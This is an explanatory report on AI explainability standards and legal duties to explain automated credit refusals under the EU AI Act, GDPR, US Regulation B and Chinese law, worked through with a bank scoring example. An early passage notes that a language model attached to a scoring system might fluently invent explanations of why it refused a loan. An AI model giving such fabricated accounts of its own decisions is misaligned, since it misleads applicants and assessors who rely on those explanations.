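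The group also debated whether a plain log was enough or whether people needed an explanation of it. An explanation is easier to use, but the system has to interpret its own behaviour to produce one, and the interpretation can be wrong. This objection is more serious now that a supplier can attach a language model that fluently answers questions such as "why did you refuse this loan?" The answer might be invented, but an assessor who checks only whether the system has an explanation function would find that it does. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

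Another problem with P2976 is that its scope treats explainability as a property of the system and does not mention an audience. Unless the finished standard specifies who has to understand the explanations, a supplier could call a system "fully explainable" when only its developers can understand them. IEEE 7001 largely avoids this problem by scoring systems separately for each group.

The guide's flexibility helps while a team is choosing its methods, since a bank and a hospital need different explanations and better techniques may appear. Once a supplier makes claims to others, even crude requirements are more useful than flexibility, because they let an outsider catch a false claim. A bank buying a scoring system should ask for its IEEE 7001 scores for all five stakeholder groups, and for the fidelity tests supporting any claim to level 3 or 4 for users.

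## How far the guide helps with legal duties to explain

A bank buying a scoring system can protect itself in the contract, but an applicant it refuses has to rely on the law. The law may require a company to tell people that AI is in use, to give professional users enough information to interpret the AI's output, or to give an affected person reasons for a decision. The guide's methods are most useful for informing professional users. They can supply part of the reasons for a decision, but they don't help with telling people that AI is in use.

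The EU's AI Act contains all three duties. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the dates by postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems.

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Tell people they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by generative systems already on the market) |
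| Articles 13 and 14 | Make a high-risk system understandable to the organisations and staff who use it | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I |
| Article 86 | Explain a decision to the person it affects | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably without practical effect until 2 December 2027 |

Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's model is high-risk. The entry is limited to natural persons, so it does not cover companies that apply for loans.

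### Telling people that AI is in use

Article 50(1), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The rule covers a chatbot that answers questions about loans on the bank's website, but not the scoring model, because it never interacts with the applicant.

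Article 26(11) is the relevant provision for the scoring model. Under it, organisations that use Annex III systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. The postponement covers this article too, so it applies from December 2027. A sentence on the application form would probably be enough, and adding an attribution would not improve it.

### Helping the loan officer interpret the score

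The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and give deployers what they need to interpret that output.

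Under Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who supervise the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A loan officer who sees only "545, refuse" can do little of this. If the officer also sees that the debt ratio lowered the score by 45 points, they can check the ratio against the file and notice a debt that the applicant has already repaid.

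The guide fits best here. It would help a provider choose an explanation suited to loan officers, and its measures could supply figures for the instructions, such as how often the explanation agrees with the real model (46 of 50 cases, for example). aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a resource for engineers, likewise lists explainability techniques as a direct source of the information Article 13 requires about explaining output.

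But a provider whose system cannot explain its output might rely on the words "where applicable" to leave that item out, arguing that a good manual makes the score interpretable enough. The bank would still have a duty to explain its decisions to applicants, and the system would make that hard. The bank should settle this in the purchase contract. If the bank instead builds its own system around a rented model, the amended Article 25 requires a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply.

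### Giving the applicant reasons

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given many refused applicants in the EU a right to reasons. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences of automated decisions about them. It chiefly concerns decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects.

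The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances inadequate. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data in the assessment. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would do. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

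That suggestion describes a changed-input statement. The bank could tell its applicant that it would have approved the application if the debt ratio had been 40% instead of 45%. The words "actually applied" also make fidelity a legal concern, because an explanation based on a formula that behaves differently from the model describes principles the bank did not apply.

The court also ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A bank therefore can't refuse every request on the ground that its supplier considers the model confidential.

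Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's definition of an automated decision, the article does not require the decision to be solely automated, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It should therefore matter most when a loan officer reads the score and then uses their own judgment to decide.

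It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The July 2026 amendment did not postpone it, but the article depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027. An applicant could argue that it is enough that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The more natural reading is that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

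Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank that introduces its model in 2026 and does not change its design could stay outside these rules indefinitely, although the GDPR has no such exemption. Banks retrain their models regularly, and lawyers are likely to argue over when retraining counts as a change of design.

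The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that test, telling an applicant "your debt ratio was too high" is not enough unless the applicant also learns which debts the bank counted.

### The same refusal under US and Chinese law

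US law is more specific about what a lender must write. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. After a refusal, the lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

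The commentary also describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to pick the reasons. It can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the loan example, these methods give different answers. Suppose applicants who just pass have an average income of 48, a debt ratio of 42 and four years in the job, which gives exactly 560 points.

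| Input | Points compared with all applicants | Points compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −16 |
| Debt ratio | −45 | −9 |
| Years in the job | +10 | +10 |
| Starting score | 600 | 560 |
| Applicant's score | 545 | 545 |

Both columns correctly explain the same score. The applicant's main problem is debt when compared with everyone, but income when compared with people who narrowly got a loan. The bank should give both reasons. It should also choose its comparison group in advance, so that it can't pick the group that gives the less embarrassing reason.

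The commentary's methods suit traditional scorecards, which award separate points for each factor. A black-box model has no such points, so a lender has to estimate each factor's effect with a method like SHAP, and an unfaithful estimate can put false reasons in the notice. If the estimate missed that the applicant's postcode lowered the score, the notice would omit a principal reason. The commentary forbids that omission even if the applicant would not see how the factor relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so Regulation B does not require a changed-input statement.

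Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decision-making to be transparent and its results to be fair. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The article does not specify what the explanation must contain. WeBank, which led the guide's working group, is subject to this law, and the guide gives a lender in its position a reasonable way to decide what to include.

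### What an explanation method can't supply

The bank could combine the following statements in a letter to its applicant. The first two need XAI or a test of the model, and the rest come from the bank's own records.

| Statement to the applicant | Evidence | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| "The main reasons were your debt ratio and your income." | Attributions, after a fidelity test | Regulation B, and the "main elements" in Article 86 |
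| "With a debt ratio of 40%, you would have been approved." | A second run of the real model | GDPR |
| "A loan officer reviewed the score and was free to overrule it." | The bank's procedures and the officer's notes | The "role of the AI system" in Article 86 |
| "We took your debts from a credit agency's record dated 3 May." | The bank's data records | GDPR, and any challenge to the data |

A bank could easily get the statement about the loan officer wrong. If officers overrule the model once in ten thousand cases, their freedom to do so is mostly theoretical, and the bank may in practice be making automated decisions. In December 2023, in an earlier case on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. An attribution cannot show how much weight the officers give the score,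 so the bank would have to examine how often they depart from it.

Attributions can explain why the applicant scored 545, but not why the bank set the pass mark at 560 or whether it may lawfully use a particular input. For decisions made solely by automated means, the GDPR also generally gives people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result, so the bank needs staff with the authority to change a decision, even if its explanations are good.

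### Why following the guide gives no presumption of conformity

Under EU product law, a company can prove compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard. The European Commission requests these standards from the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Once the Official Journal publishes a standard's reference, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

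The guide can't provide this presumption because IEEE is not one of the three bodies and 2894 contains no requirements to conform to. The European bodies do adopt outside work, mostly from ISO and IEC, international bodies with which they have agreements. An IEEE document can reach them indirectly if ISO and IEC adopt it first. ISO and IEC were adopting IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical design, when Soler Garrido and colleagues wrote in January 2023. Even by that route, a guide would need rewriting as requirements.

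Official backing alone doesn't create the presumption either. The Commission encourages and assesses the Act's codes of practice, but the European Parliament and Council note in the July 2026 amendment that these codes don't grant the presumption.

The European standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC put logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. The Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

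Providers may prove compliance without a harmonised standard. A bank could describe its work with the guide in its technical documentation to show how it chose and tested its explanations, but it would itself have to argue that this satisfies Article 13. Even with a finished European standard, the presumption of conformity would cover only the requirements for the system, not the deployer's duty in Article 86 or the GDPR.

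### What the Joint Research Centre found in IEEE's work

Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, examined eight IEEE documents to see which could support the AI Act, then still a proposal. Five were standards or similar documents, including the draft of IEEE 7001, and three were sets of certification criteria. The eight included one document from IEEE's 2800 series, on evaluating deep learning, but not the guide. The researchers name other documents in that series as possible later work.

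Two experts independently reviewed each document, using a questionnaire on points such as maturity, level of detail and how easily someone could check compliance. They then met to agree on a rating, and scored from 0 to 1 how broadly and deeply the document covered each relevant article. Other experts compared the most promising documents with work by ISO and IEC. The scores are judgements reached in discussion, and the study describes them as indicative.

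The draft of 7001 scored 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency towards users. The transparency score was low because the draft dealt mainly with understanding a system's behaviour, while Article 13 also requires the instructions to include a long list of details. The reviewers most valued the draft's advice on logging decisions, intermediate states and internal events, which they found missing elsewhere. They also thought its lower levels for users, with manuals and interactive training, fitted the Act well. They found much less on how a person can intervene and take control.

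They were more sceptical about the highest levels, which require explanations of individual decisions. The Commission had asked for consolidated and robust methods, and they thought few XAI techniques were accepted widely enough as good practice to put in a standard. An explanation might misrepresent the model or change from one run to the next, and users might misunderstand it or trust the system too much because of it. The study therefore recommended prioritising simpler means, such as good documentation, suitable interfaces and well-calibrated confidence figures, and pointed out that the proposal did not require every high-risk system to be explainable.

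They thought the case for XAI was stronger among developers, who can use it to find faults and test robustness. That would support compliance with Article 15, on accuracy and robustness. This use also suits the guide, which is intended for developers.

The study's case against relying on advanced explanations is weaker today because the 2021 proposal contained no equivalent of Article 86. A manual and a confidence figure may satisfy Article 13, but they cannot give an applicant the main elements of a particular refusal. The study's technical objections still stand, and the guide only partly addresses them. Its measures of fidelity and sensitivity cover two of the faults the study lists, but it sets no thresholds for them, so each bank must decide how much error is acceptable.

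The guide also seems unlikely to be considered if the exercise is repeated. Soler Garrido and colleagues report that the European committee's advisory group did not consider documents without binding content when it looked for standards that could put the Act into practice.

### Does the AI Act confuse its own terms?

Teodorescu and colleagues complain that the AI Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They argue that companies can't tell what they must provide, and that the resulting risk of liability will deter investment. They want the law to define each term, and suggest defining explainability as a system's ability to give reasons that at least experts in the field can understand.

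The best reply is that Article 13 uses the words for different things. Transparency is a property of the system's operation, and its stated purpose is to let deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately, so interpreting is something the deployer does. The instructions must separately cover the system's ability to help explain its output and the information deployers need to interpret it, which would be pointless if explaining and interpreting were the same. At the bank, the attributions help explain the score of 545, and a note warning that scores within 10 points of the limit are unreliable helps the officer interpret it.

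Definitions would also be hard to agree on. Teodorescu and colleagues define interpretability both as a model's capacity to represent cause and effect in a way people readily understand and as how well experts can understand an algorithm's outputs given the complexity of its design. A law that adopted either definition might have excluded useful methods.

Their complaint is more convincing when it concerns thresholds. "Sufficiently transparent" and "meaningful" don't set one, so a bank can't know in advance whether agreement in 46 of 50 cases is enough. Standards for particular fields, regulators' decisions and more judgments like *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might solve this problem, but better definitions would not.

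Teodorescu and colleagues propose yearly self-assessments on a public platform, with scores for explainability and fairness that an outside body could audit. They briefly mention IEEE's guide as one of several existing frameworks but do not base the audits on it. The laws give it no official role either. The GDPR, Regulation B's rules on notices and China's law are all older than the guide, and the AI Act leaves the choice of technical standards to the European bodies. An auditor may still use the guide as a checklist, but would have to set and justify the pass marks.
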